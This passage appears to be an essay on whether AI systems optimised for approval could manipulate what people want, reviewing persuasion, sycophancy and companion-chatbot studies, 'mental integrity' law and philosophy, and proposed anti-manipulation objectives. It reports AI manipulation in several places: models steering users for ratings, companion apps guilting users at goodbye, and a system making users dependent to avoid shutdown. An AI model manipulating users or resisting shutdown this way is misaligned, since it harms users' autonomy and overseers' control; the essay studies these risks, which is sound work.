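This matters to anyone who uses satisfaction as a welfare standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs up to 80% of ordinary conversations and 86% of those in which the assistant makes their decisions for them. An assistant that had to keep its approval rate at 83% could do so by taking over the decisions in half its conversations, even if nobody had asked for more dependent users.

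Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. People seem to give lower ratings when they regret being influenced, which they can't do if they haven't noticed the influence. Training a system on these ratings would therefore give it some incentive to avoid causing regret, but little to avoid misleading people who would never find out.

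The people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less obliging answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistant changed, the users changed, or different users began leaving ratings.

Companies often train assistants on the scores of a model of people's preferences rather than on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such *preference model*, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. It chose disempowering answers about as often as random selection would have. This is more reassuring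 than the ratings because the preference model didn't favour disempowering answers, though it didn't discourage them either. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was also sometimes inconsistent.

### Persuasion on purpose

Experiments in which researchers tell an AI model to persuade people give much better evidence of cause and effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, which Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health.

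About a third of the participants in each field read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a particular fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these participants, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts with the other half. Everyone then had a chance to act, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment.

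The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows about changing sides or switching include only people who at first opposed the side the cards or the model argued for.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
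| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested a bonus in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up money to try their chosen supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI model changed beliefs more than actions. The odds that someone would switch funds were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards, but the odds that they would invest their bonus were only 1.5 times as high. The small differences in donations and in paying for supplements could easily be due to chance. In the health studies, the model with a hidden goal did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences, and it did worse at strengthening them. Since the cards were one-sided too, these comparisons measure only what a conversation adds to ordinary persuasion.

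In most comparisons, telling the model to manipulate made no clear difference to how much it influenced people, although in the policy studies it raised the share of its messages that used a manipulative tactic from about 9% to 30%. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to persuade. A language model identified the tactics, and in difficult cases it matched human judges only 57% of the time. If these results hold up, a rule against scaring people or making them feel guilty would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

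Akbulut and colleagues asked for people's views and gave them a chance to act immediately after the chat, so the study can't show how much of any effect remained a week later. The funds and supplements were also fictional. Someone who moves money from one fictional fund to another has changed her mind about which will grow faster, but presumably wants to be better off just as much as before. An ambition she has held for twenty years may be much harder to change.

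The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026). In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, it compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

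Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information an AI system can produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. An optimiser could therefore wear down someone's ambition mainly by producing more relevant points than she can answer, and may not need any special psychological trick.

### Sycophancy, dependence and companion chatbots

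Assistants can also influence people without being given a goal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, examines how people handle conflicts with others after an AI model has taken their side. In one of its analyses, sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 1.1 points and lowered their ratings of how likely they were to repair the relationship by about 0.5. People also thought the sycophantic answers were better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The analysis measured beliefs and intentions, so it does not show whether anyone failed to apologise.

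*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study whose sample matched the American census. Over those three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to go to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. When participants could choose among styles of AI response, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

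This is the closest any of these experiments comes to changing what people want. If an assistant always sides with the woman who wants to see more of her brother, she may begin to find his company hard work and stop missing him, without anyone having planned it. But the study recorded people's satisfaction and where they would turn for advice, and losing interest in a brother would be a much larger change. Some users may also have learned something true, for example that their friends give poor advice.

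Trials that looked for dependence have had mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

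In a study by OpenAI and MIT, people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier, more dependent on them and less sociable. Participants decided for themselves how much to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the questionnaires, which used a four-point scale for loneliness and a five-point scale for emotional dependence. These can show that someone relies on a chatbot, but not whether she has given up anything else she wanted.

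Companion chatbots, which present themselves as friends or partners, seem more likely to create lasting attachments. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) set out to test whether using one of them, Replika, for three weeks would help or harm people's relationships compared with a non-AI activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this kind, in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

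That is a useful check on claims of addiction, but a trial of this size would miss a slow change. Suppose people rate how much they want something from 0 to 100, and their ratings typically vary by 20 points. With about 91 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more. If a companion reduced the rating by one point a month, the trial would almost certainly miss the change, even though it would reach 60 points in five years.

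Companion apps can immediately affect a user's choice to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of six major apps, which found that five responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and that these tactics significantly increased engagement.

Following an AI assistant's advice doesn't necessarily make people better off. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being, although Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI model's personal advice. A designer therefore can't treat people's willingness to take advice as evidence that the advice helps them.

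### From these findings to the feared case

Researchers have now observed several parts of the feared case, but in separate studies. Williams and colleagues watched a model learn to steer simulated users because this raised its ratings. DeepMind's experiments changed real people's beliefs, and some of their choices, within a single conversation. The surveys and ratings show that people often like answers that flatter them or make decisions for them.

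The case of the woman with ten wants goes beyond these results. It assumes that an AI system could make a real person permanently stop wanting something important to her, that this would raise her satisfaction with less effort than helping her would, and that training on real people's approval would lead the system to discover this. None of these experiments shows any of those things happening. The assumption about training seems the safest, given how quickly a small model found similar strategies in simulation. It is much less certain that long-held wants can be removed so easily.

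A direct test would record people's ambitions before they had used an assistant, then randomly assign them one trained to win their approval or one trained to help with their stated goals. Researchers would ask about their ambitions again months after taking the assistant away. An ethics board would have good reason to object if the researchers expected the approval-trained assistant to change people's ambitions. Companies could still learn a lot by comparing versions of products they already sell, if they asked users what they wanted before measuring their satisfaction.

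## Mental integrity: what it protects, and whether welfare and autonomy already cover it

If a system changes what people want, they may feel no regret and rate it highly, so checking on them afterwards may not reveal the change. A designer could instead restrict what the system may do to people's minds. *Mental integrity* is protection against interference that changes a person's mental states without their valid permission or by bypassing their reasoning. Its defenders model it on bodily integrity, which requires surgeons to ask before operating.

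The definition depends on what counts as "interference", since people constantly alter each other's minds. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, compares two ways of making someone believe that it will rain. Electrically stimulating the part of the person's brain that holds the belief is interference, but telling them the forecast is not. Deception, threats, framing and suggestive associations fall in between, and Douglas doubts that intuition alone can settle which of them count as interference.

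### Health, privacy and liberty

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposes four rights that are easy to confuse: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The table compares them with mental health and freedom of thought, using the example of a woman who owns a headset that can both record and stimulate her brain.

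| Idea | What it concerns | A breach using the headset |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Whether her mind works well, without serious distress | Stimulation leaves her anxious for months |
| Mental privacy | Who can find out what is in her mind | The maker sells a record of her moods |
| Freedom of thought | Whether she can form and hold opinions without coercion or punishment | The police use it to find and punish dissenters |
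| Cognitive liberty | Whether she decides how to use her own mind, with or without such devices | Her employer forces her to wear it |
| Psychological continuity | Whether she remains recognisably the same person | Stimulation leaves her unable to recognise her past life as hers |
| Mental integrity | Whether others interfere with her mental states | The maker secretly makes her fond of a brand |

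Writers define mental integrity in different ways. *On Neurorights* reports that Andrea Lavazza defines it as a person's mastery of her mental states and brain data, which makes it nearly the same as cognitive liberty and includes much of mental privacy. Ienca and Andorno define it as protection from harmful manipulation. Other scholars think the right to freedom of thought already forbids manipulating people's opinions.

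The difference between mental integrity and mental health matters most here, because an optimiser that secretly cheers someone up may improve her mental health while violating her mental integrity. Privacy rules would not stop it either if she had willingly given the system all the information it needed. *Defending Minds From Algorithms*, a Millennium Post opinion piece by two Indian law academics, makes a similar complaint about AI companions, arguing that privacy law is aimed at stolen data and can fail to cover influence that bypasses a person's will.

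### What counts as a breach

In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination. They thought it strange that cutting someone's hair could be a crime when deliberately making her suffer mentally often was not. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) lists some of the interferences Bublitz and Merkel had in mind: a restaurant spikes its drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online shop uses subliminal images, and someone covertly alters another person's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

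Bublitz and Merkel hold that severe interference undermines a person's control over her mind or exploits an existing weakness. But people have less of this control than they tend to think. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart 2025) reports the objection that thoughts and desires mostly just arise, and that nobody can change a belief simply by wanting to. So a right to control one's mind also needs an account of which influences take that control away.

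Ienca and Andorno give a more exact account, on which an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A chatbot could never meet the first condition, because its words reach the brain through the eyes and ears. Ligthart adds that the harm condition seems to permit secretly stimulating people's brains to make them happier or less aggressive, which many would consider an obvious breach.

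The harm condition is an even bigger problem if the rule is meant to constrain an optimiser. If harm means faring badly by the system's own welfare standard, then a woman who has been made content is unharmed, and the third constraint fails in the same case as the first. A useful definition has to identify interference without depending on whether she ends up worse off.

Douglas and Forsberg drop the harm condition and describe the right as one against significant, nonconsensual interference with the mind. One of their three reasons why the law might recognise this right is an intuition about a barista who secretly medicates a customer. Slipping a mild antidepressant into his coffee because he looks a little down seems worse than slipping in a mild asthma drug because he looks wheezy, or at least wrong in a different way, although both drugs intrude equally on his body. Another is consistency.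 People usually justify the right to bodily integrity by saying that we own ourselves or need to run our own lives, and both arguments apply at least as well to the mind.

The remaining reason is that technology can now affect the mind without touching the body. In Douglas and Forsberg's example, a budding neuroscientist sneaks into her housemate's room at night and holds magnets just above the housemate's scalp to relieve the pain of a sore leg. It would be hard to prosecute this as an assault on the body. Douglas and Forsberg are not convinced that these reasons justify a legal right. The argument from consistency seems the strongest for AI, since it doesn't depend on any device. The barista case is less convincing, because mood affects nearly everything a person does that day, which alone might explain why the antidepressant seems worse.

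Ligthart also prefers a test of significance, and would consider directness and harm only when asking whether a breach was justified. He argues that the right would not cover every upsetting remark, because human rights mostly bind states and people implicitly consent to much everyday influence, for instance by reading the news. Neither point helps much with AI systems, because private companies run most of them, and someone who opens a chatbot has agreed to a conversation but not to a hidden plan to change what she wants.

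### What the law says

*Article 3* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity, and requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology. According to the European Commission's *Know your rights*, national authorities have to comply only when they implement EU law. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* finds similar protection in several other treaties, but none of them defines mental integrity.

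According to Ligthart, the European Court of Human Rights treats mental integrity as part of the right to private life and has applied it to bullying at school, defamation and well-founded fear of abuse. The effects have to be "sufficiently adverse", and the court has not settled what that means for the mind. For the body, the threshold is low, since even taking a cheek swab without consent meets it. If the court applied the same threshold to the mind, secretly making someone happier might well meet it.

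Chile went further by amending its constitution. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* reports that Chile's Congress approved a reform in 2021 endorsing rights to physical and mental integrity. The amended text requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied this protection in a case against Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded the brain activity of a former senator, Guido Girardi, and ordered the company to delete his data. The dispute was mainly about mental privacy, since Girardi did not complain that the headset had altered his thinking. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, but it is not binding and is not about persuasion by chatbots.

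Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the case of the optimiser. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to her or others.

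The Act would cover a chatbot that manipulated a lonely user into handing over his savings. It would probably not cover the system that spent months talking a woman out of four of her ambitions, even if a court found the system's methods manipulative. The Act's recitals explain significant harm mainly as important damage to health or finances, and she is healthy, solvent and pleased with the result. Requiring significant harm keeps ordinary advertising out of the courts, but also excludes many cases in which a system makes people content with less.

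### The argument for a third constraint

The case for making mental integrity an invariant, alongside welfare and autonomy, can be set out as follows.

1. An optimiser that must meet a standard will change people's attitudes if that is the cheapest way to meet it.
2. Changing attitudes can satisfy any welfare standard that depends on them.
3. It can also satisfy any autonomy standard that looks only at people's present wants or present consent.
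4. Content conditions resist this, because they don't depend on what people want. But for the same reason, they let a system override people who want something else.
5. History conditions resist it without dictating what anyone should want, because they look at how minds came to be as they are.
6. Holding a system to a history condition means protecting mental integrity.
7. So any set of constraints that resists both evasion and overriding has to protect mental integrity.

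The fourth step is a little too strong, because people can decline the opportunities that Nussbaum's list of capabilities guarantees. But the list doesn't protect their wish to use those opportunities, and that is enough for the argument.

The sixth step depends on an important, unstated choice about how to apply a history condition. Philosophers usually apply it to a want that someone already has, to decide whether that want should count, but this misses ambitions the person has lost. Mental integrity therefore has to be a rule about conduct that forbids removing ambitions as well as installing them.

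The fifth step is only that history conditions resist evasion. Over time, a system can still change someone by small steps she approves of, or by choosing true and relevant arguments that all support the same conclusion. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that a right to mental integrity covers some changes made through processes that are insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. His examples include subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in computer games. The evening conversations are harder to classify, because the woman did respond to reasons, though the system chose them for their effect on her.

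### Does autonomy already include it?

A philosopher who accepts all seven steps could still deny that mental integrity is a third constraint, separate from welfare and autonomy, because some theories of autonomy already forbid bypassing a person's reasoning. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) analyses the right against mental interference as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. On this view, the designer only needs a better theory of autonomy.

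Douglas argues that autonomy cannot explain everything that is wrong with mental interference. He starts with the example of Lucien, who has been feeling gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. One night Lucien's housemate puts electrodes on Lucien's head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which cheers him up for a week. The housemate's act seems wrong, and the obvious explanation is that it reduces Lucien's control over his moods.

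Douglas then changes the story to remove that explanation. Suppose a brain tumour causes the gloom, so Lucien already had no control over it. His housemate still seems to wrong him by adjusting it. A second change removes another possible explanation, that the wrong lies in making Lucien's mood the product of someone else's interference. In this version, a barista has been spiking his coffee with a gloom-inducing drug, so his mood was already the product of interference, but it still seems wrong for his housemate to adjust it.

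A defender of autonomy could reply that Lucien's mood affects how he later reasons and what he pursues. In Douglas's last version, the drug therefore causes gloom only in dreams where Lucien lies watching clouds and thinks about nothing. He never remembers these dreams, and the housemate's current makes them slightly less unpleasant without affecting his waking life. Douglas thinks the housemate still wrongs him, at least mildly. Part of the wrong is the intrusion on his body, but Douglas thinks the wrong would be less serious, or at least different in kind, if the current had changed Lucien's brain by the same amount without changing his experience. Douglas infers that the mind has its own protection.

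The argument is ingenious, but it ends up depending on a very faint intuition. Many readers will object mainly to the electrodes, and will find it difficult to imagine electrodes with no mental effect and judge how much less they would mind those. Even if Douglas is right, the wrong that autonomy leaves unexplained is a mild one done to a sleeping man, and it would hardly justify a new constraint on powerful AI systems.

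The versions in which Lucien's gloom does hold him back give a better reason to keep integrity separate. Douglas points out that lifting the gloom might increase his overall control of his life. Suppose designers score autonomy from 0 to 100 and require at least 75. Gloom keeps Lucien at 60, and patient encouragement would raise him to 70. Secret stimulation would raise him to 85, or 80 after a 5-point penalty for interfering with his mind. Even with the penalty, only the stimulation meets the requirement.

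A defender of autonomy can fix this by making the ban on interference absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can outweigh it. But the ban then works as a separate invariant, even if she still calls it part of autonomy, and the name matters less than whether a system can trade the ban away.

### Would objective welfare and non-domination be enough?

Another way to avoid adding a third constraint is to choose better versions of the first two. The welfare constraint could use an objective list of goods, so that making people content with less would not satisfy it. The autonomy constraint could require non-domination, meaning that nobody, including the system, has unchecked power over anyone else. People would then have health, education and friends, and could switch the system off.

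An off switch and limits on power are probably the strongest pair of constraints available without mentioning mental integrity. Inspectors can test an off switch far more easily than they can check whether someone acquired a desire properly. Limits on power also reduce a system's opportunities to reshape people, since regulators could forbid it to spend months alone with anyone.

It still permits some interference. In one of Douglas's variants, Lucien knows about his housemate's plan and could easily stop it by locking his bedroom door, but he never gets round to it. The stimulation improves his mood, yet Douglas thinks it is just as wrong. Similarly, the woman who lost her ambitions might have kept everything on the list and been able to end the conversations whenever she liked.

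A defender of non-domination could reply that Pettit counts deceptive or non-rational shaping of desires as interference. But then non-domination covers such cases because it includes a rule about how people may be influenced, which is most of what mental integrity requires.

### An unrequested cure for despair

Opponents worry that protecting mental integrity would prevent changes that people welcome, such as those they seek in therapy. But people can usually give valid consent to therapy, and Douglas accepts that they can waive the right and that trivial interference does not infringe it. People can also consent in advance, as when a patient agrees that doctors may sedate him if he later becomes delirious. Teaching and argument mostly work through reasoning, so a good definition of the right would allow them without requiring consent each time.

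The hard cases involve people who would benefit from a change but refuse it. Suppose a man has been in despair for the two years since his son died. He understands what treatment involves and doesn't want it. He is not suicidal, but he sees nobody and enjoys nothing. An AI system in his home could lift his mood without drugs or electrodes. Douglas describes one such method, in which a sound is played during sleep that the sleeper unconsciously associates with past good news. The system predicts that he would recover and never know why.

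Suppose there are 100 people like him (the numbers here are invented). If the system offers company, practical help and counselling, 40 of them recover within a year. If it plays the sound, 95 do. A welfare constraint alone favours the sound, and a ban on interference leaves 55 people in despair who would otherwise have recovered. Anyone who supports the ban has to accept that those people are worse off under it.

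The man's refusal wouldn't count if despair had made him unable to choose, as it sometimes does. Ligthart notes that human-rights law can permit treatment without consent when it is medically necessary. But refusing help is not in itself evidence of incapacity, and a system designed to intervene would have an incentive to diagnose incapacity. The man may also have reasons for refusing. He might think his grief is the right response to his son's death, and want it to change only as he comes to terms with what happened.

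Allowing unrequested cures is also dangerous because despair is sometimes a response to something that other people could put right, such as poverty, isolation or the system itself. If the system could treat despair without being asked, it could remove the complaint without fixing the cause. Most of the tricks in earlier examples could then pass as treatment, because a person with fewer unmet wants would usually feel better.

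A right against interference need not be absolute. Douglas thinks stronger considerations can outweigh the duty not to interfere, and most people would think doctors should step in if the man were about to kill himself. But the decision to intervene could belong to doctors and courts, who have to justify themselves to others, while the system remained bound by the strict rule. The system could still alert a doctor and carry out treatment the doctor had lawfully ordered. This division seems right, though it would fail someone in a crisis whom no human could reach in time.

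Strict protection also makes it harder to undo interference, since restoring a woman's lost ambitions without her permission would be another intrusion. *Consent in flux* describes an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing a brain-computer interface against a patient's will violates her mental integrity, because the device has become part of how she thinks. If an AI assistant came to play the same role, switching it off might also interfere with its user's mind. Douglas suggests limiting the right to mental integrity to the parts of the mind that are not in external objects. Designers would have good reason to adopt this limit, since otherwise a system could protect itself from shutdown by making people depend on it.

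### Minds made content from the start

Mental integrity protects minds that already exist, so a system could avoid violating it by creating new minds that are content from the beginning. Suppose 100 people each have 40% of their wants satisfied, and the welfare constraint requires an average of 60%. The system could create 50 digital minds that have few wants, all of them satisfied. This would raise the average to (100 × 40 + 50 × 100) / 150 = 60% without altering any existing mind.

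Excluding the new minds from the average would prevent this trick, but it would not settle whether the system had wronged them, which matters if AI systems can have interests of their own. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating willing servants, such as a robot that loves doing laundry, even if they are persons. He argues that nobody chooses the desires they start life with, since evolution and upbringing supply them, and that a desire a designer supplies is no less the robot's own. The robot does what it enjoys, and without the design it would never have existed.

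Adam Bales disagrees in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. One difficulty is that the AI does not exist when it is being designed, so the designer has no one's autonomy to violate at that time. But an act can wrong someone who does not exist yet. Someone who buries a bomb that injures a child ten years later has wronged the child, even if she was born after he buried it. The comparison is imperfect, because the child would have existed without the bomb, whereas a particular AI might not have existed without its desire to serve.

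The purpose of the design also seems relevant. The designer chose the robot's desires to make it useful to someone, whereas human desires evolved without any such purpose. The robot may still be happy, and its desires may still be its own, but the design puts its whole outlook under another agent's control. This is a reason to think that autonomy, rather than integrity, explains the objection.

It may be hard in practice to say when creation ends and interference begins. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a digital emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early states are so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of millions of years of processing, she can think clearly. The company then repeatedly tests her, erases her memories and adjusts her until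 she deeply holds the values it wants and they feel authentic to her. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values.

Bradley and Saad include brainwashing among the ways the company wrongs Emma. Protecting mental integrity would forbid many of the later adjustments, at least if Emma gave no valid permission. But it would not clearly forbid the company from setting the same values earlier, before there was a coherent mind to interfere with. A developer who wanted a contented worker would then have a reason to set the values earlier, or to delete Emma and start again.

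So a system that may create minds needs a separate rule about which kinds it may create. The rule could require that every new mind be able to examine and change its own values, which would at least exclude an aversion to reflection like Emma's. It would still allow a robot that was free to reconsider its love of laundry but never did because of how it was designed.

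## Whether a rule against reshaping minds can be written

To protect mental integrity, a developer would need a rule that distinguishes manipulation from good advice. Both change what people want, and both can consist entirely of true statements. A ban on changing what people want would stop a doctor from mentioning side effects. A rule that allowed only changes for the better would leave the AI system to decide what is better. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the distinction.

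Suppose an airline pilot lost her medical certificate two years ago because of a heart condition. She still thinks about flying every day, and she asks an AI assistant to help her care less about it. The assistant could help her grieve and look for other work. It could tell her that the aviation authority now reviews cases like hers, which might make her care more. Or it could make flying seem childish to her over many conversations. Most people would welcome the first two but object to the third, even though it may be the quickest way to do what she asked. A good rule should therefore allow the first two and forbid the third.

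### Comparing her with someone the system left alone

Max Harms suggested comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. His 2024 essay *Formal Faux Corrigibility* tries to define a corrigible AI, meaning one that helps people correct it or shut it down. His formula multiplies the power a plan gives people by a similarity score, which is 1 if their values would be the same as under inaction and approaches 0 the more they would differ. A plan that gave people 10 points of power but had a similarity score of 0.5 would score 5, so it would lose to a plan that gave them 6 points and left their values alone.

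Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, notes that Harms offered this only as a stopgap. Harms did not know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, so his formula penalises both. He admitted that the formula would discourage an AI system even from talking about the history of philosophy.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with brain-like motivations, objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant to protect only terminal values, which are the things people want for their own sake. The system could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that would change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded that his objection might be overstated, though he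 still didn't know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal.

With Harms's distinction, the rule would still allow a lot of ordinary advice. The assistant could tell the pilot about the reviews, since that would mainly change her plans. But she loves flying for its own sake, so the rule would discourage the help with grief that she asked for. The pig example suggests that the rule would also discourage sharing some true and relevant information.

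A further difficulty is that doing nothing leaves her open to everyone else's influence. Suppose that, without the assistant, she would have joined an online group that sells fake heart cures and learned to despise doctors. An assistant that kept her away from the group would make her values differ from the baseline, and would lose points for it. Harms noticed a related oddity. His rule would allow the stories about pigs if the system needed them to cancel some other influence and bring him back to the values he would have had under inaction. (He has since withdrawn the formula because of a separate flaw in how it measures power.)

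### Comparing her with a wiser self

A more generous baseline is what the person would conclude if she had unlimited time to think in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved her away. If the pilot would eventually decide to go on loving aviation and teach cadets, making flying seem childish to her is manipulation, even though she asked to care less.

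Unlike the comparison with inaction, this allows people to grow. But only the direction of influence matters under this test, so a lie that moved her towards the right conclusion would count as counsel. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a definite result. Someone with unlimited time might go mad, and many people might never reach true beliefs. A system that was confident about the result might also refuse correction from the people it serves now. As with hypothetical consent, the system would be relying on its own prediction.

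A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a variant from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, but warns that the summary may not be exact. The variant replaces the single ideal self with all the future selves a person might become, depending on what the system does now. Each of them can ask an honest AI what happened in the other possible futures. The system acts only if these selves, taken together, approve.

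Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The version of the person who saw it approves of the result, but nearly all the other versions learn what the advertisement led to and reject it. The system's action therefore no longer determines who judges it. Likewise, a version of the pilot who had learned to sneer at flying would be only one of many judges.

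The result depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose an experience would make someone care one point more about cats, and nothing would make her care less. If selves who had the experience and selves who never had it count equally, the system should move her by about half a point. If those who never had it count nine times as much, it should move her by a tenth. The commenter expects the method to give garbage results for very superintelligent systems if only future humans do the judging, and hopes that people could hand the judging to a trustworthy AI before systems reach that level. That may be sensible, but it assumes that somebody has already built an AI that does not manipulate people.

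### Influencing people without aiming to

A system that affects what people want might still be safe if it has no incentive to do so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to train such a system. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to damage on purpose and its correct state is hard to specify. People's preferences are their main example.

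Designers draw a diagram of how the system's actions cause its reward. Some paths run through the person's preferences, as when Russell's click-maximising algorithm makes users more predictable. The designers then score each action using the preferences she would have developed under some default action. The system still earns reward for everything else it does, but none for results it gets by changing her preferences.

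In a simple test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, and the objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

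Suppose the assistant's reward is the pilot's rating of it out of 10. If it helped her find work training other pilots, she would give it 7. If it made flying seem childish, she would give it 9 afterwards, but only 3 if judged by the wants she would have had without its influence. A system that maximised her actual rating would belittle flying, while one with a path-specific objective would help her find the training work. Unlike Harms's formula, the path-specific objective doesn't penalise the assistant if she changes her mind along the way. But it also gives the assistant no credit for helping her to care less, which is what she asked it to do.

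Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is enough only if a person's preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. They also simulated a case where preferences were not stable, in which a recommender served ten types of user who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

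This is a serious limit for an assistant that talks to someone every evening. It is also hard to check, because experiments alone cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers have to simulate the person or make assumptions about her. Carroll and colleagues' similar "natural shifts" objective still pushed Derek into life as a poet, which he hated.

Byrnes has a different objection. He expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering surprising truths and explaining them to people. He thinks a system that didn't care what people ended up believing would be unhelpful or incomprehensible, because explaining something unfamiliar requires noticing the listener's confusion and planning a better explanation. That means aiming at what she will believe and, because beliefs and desires are entangled, partly at what she will want.

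One commenter replied that a system could try to help people understand the evidence and arguments without trying to lead them to a particular conclusion. The pilot's assistant would keep rephrasing until she could explain how the reviews work and what her chances were, then stop, whether or not she applied. This answers much of the objection, since a good teacher can check that students understand an argument without requiring them to agree with it. But another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also believes he is helping people understand something true. The assistant could also steer the pilot by choosing which subjects to explain patiently, unless she or somebody else chose them.

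### Judging how the change happens

A rule could depend on how a person's values changed rather than on what they became. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, makes the same case. An assistant that refused to discuss the pilot's grief, to avoid influencing her, might prevent a legitimate change by keeping her attached to a career she has good reason to leave behind.

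Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz, one by an acceptable process and the other by a troubling one. The difference doesn't depend on whether jazz deserves to be loved. Her tentative test is how far each person determined the change for herself. This fits most clear cases, including the pilot's, since the pilot can question and stop the help with grief more easily than a campaign she doesn't know about. The test is harder to apply to someone who signs a contract to bind her future self in case her values change, because she is directing her own life but also taking control away from the person she will become.

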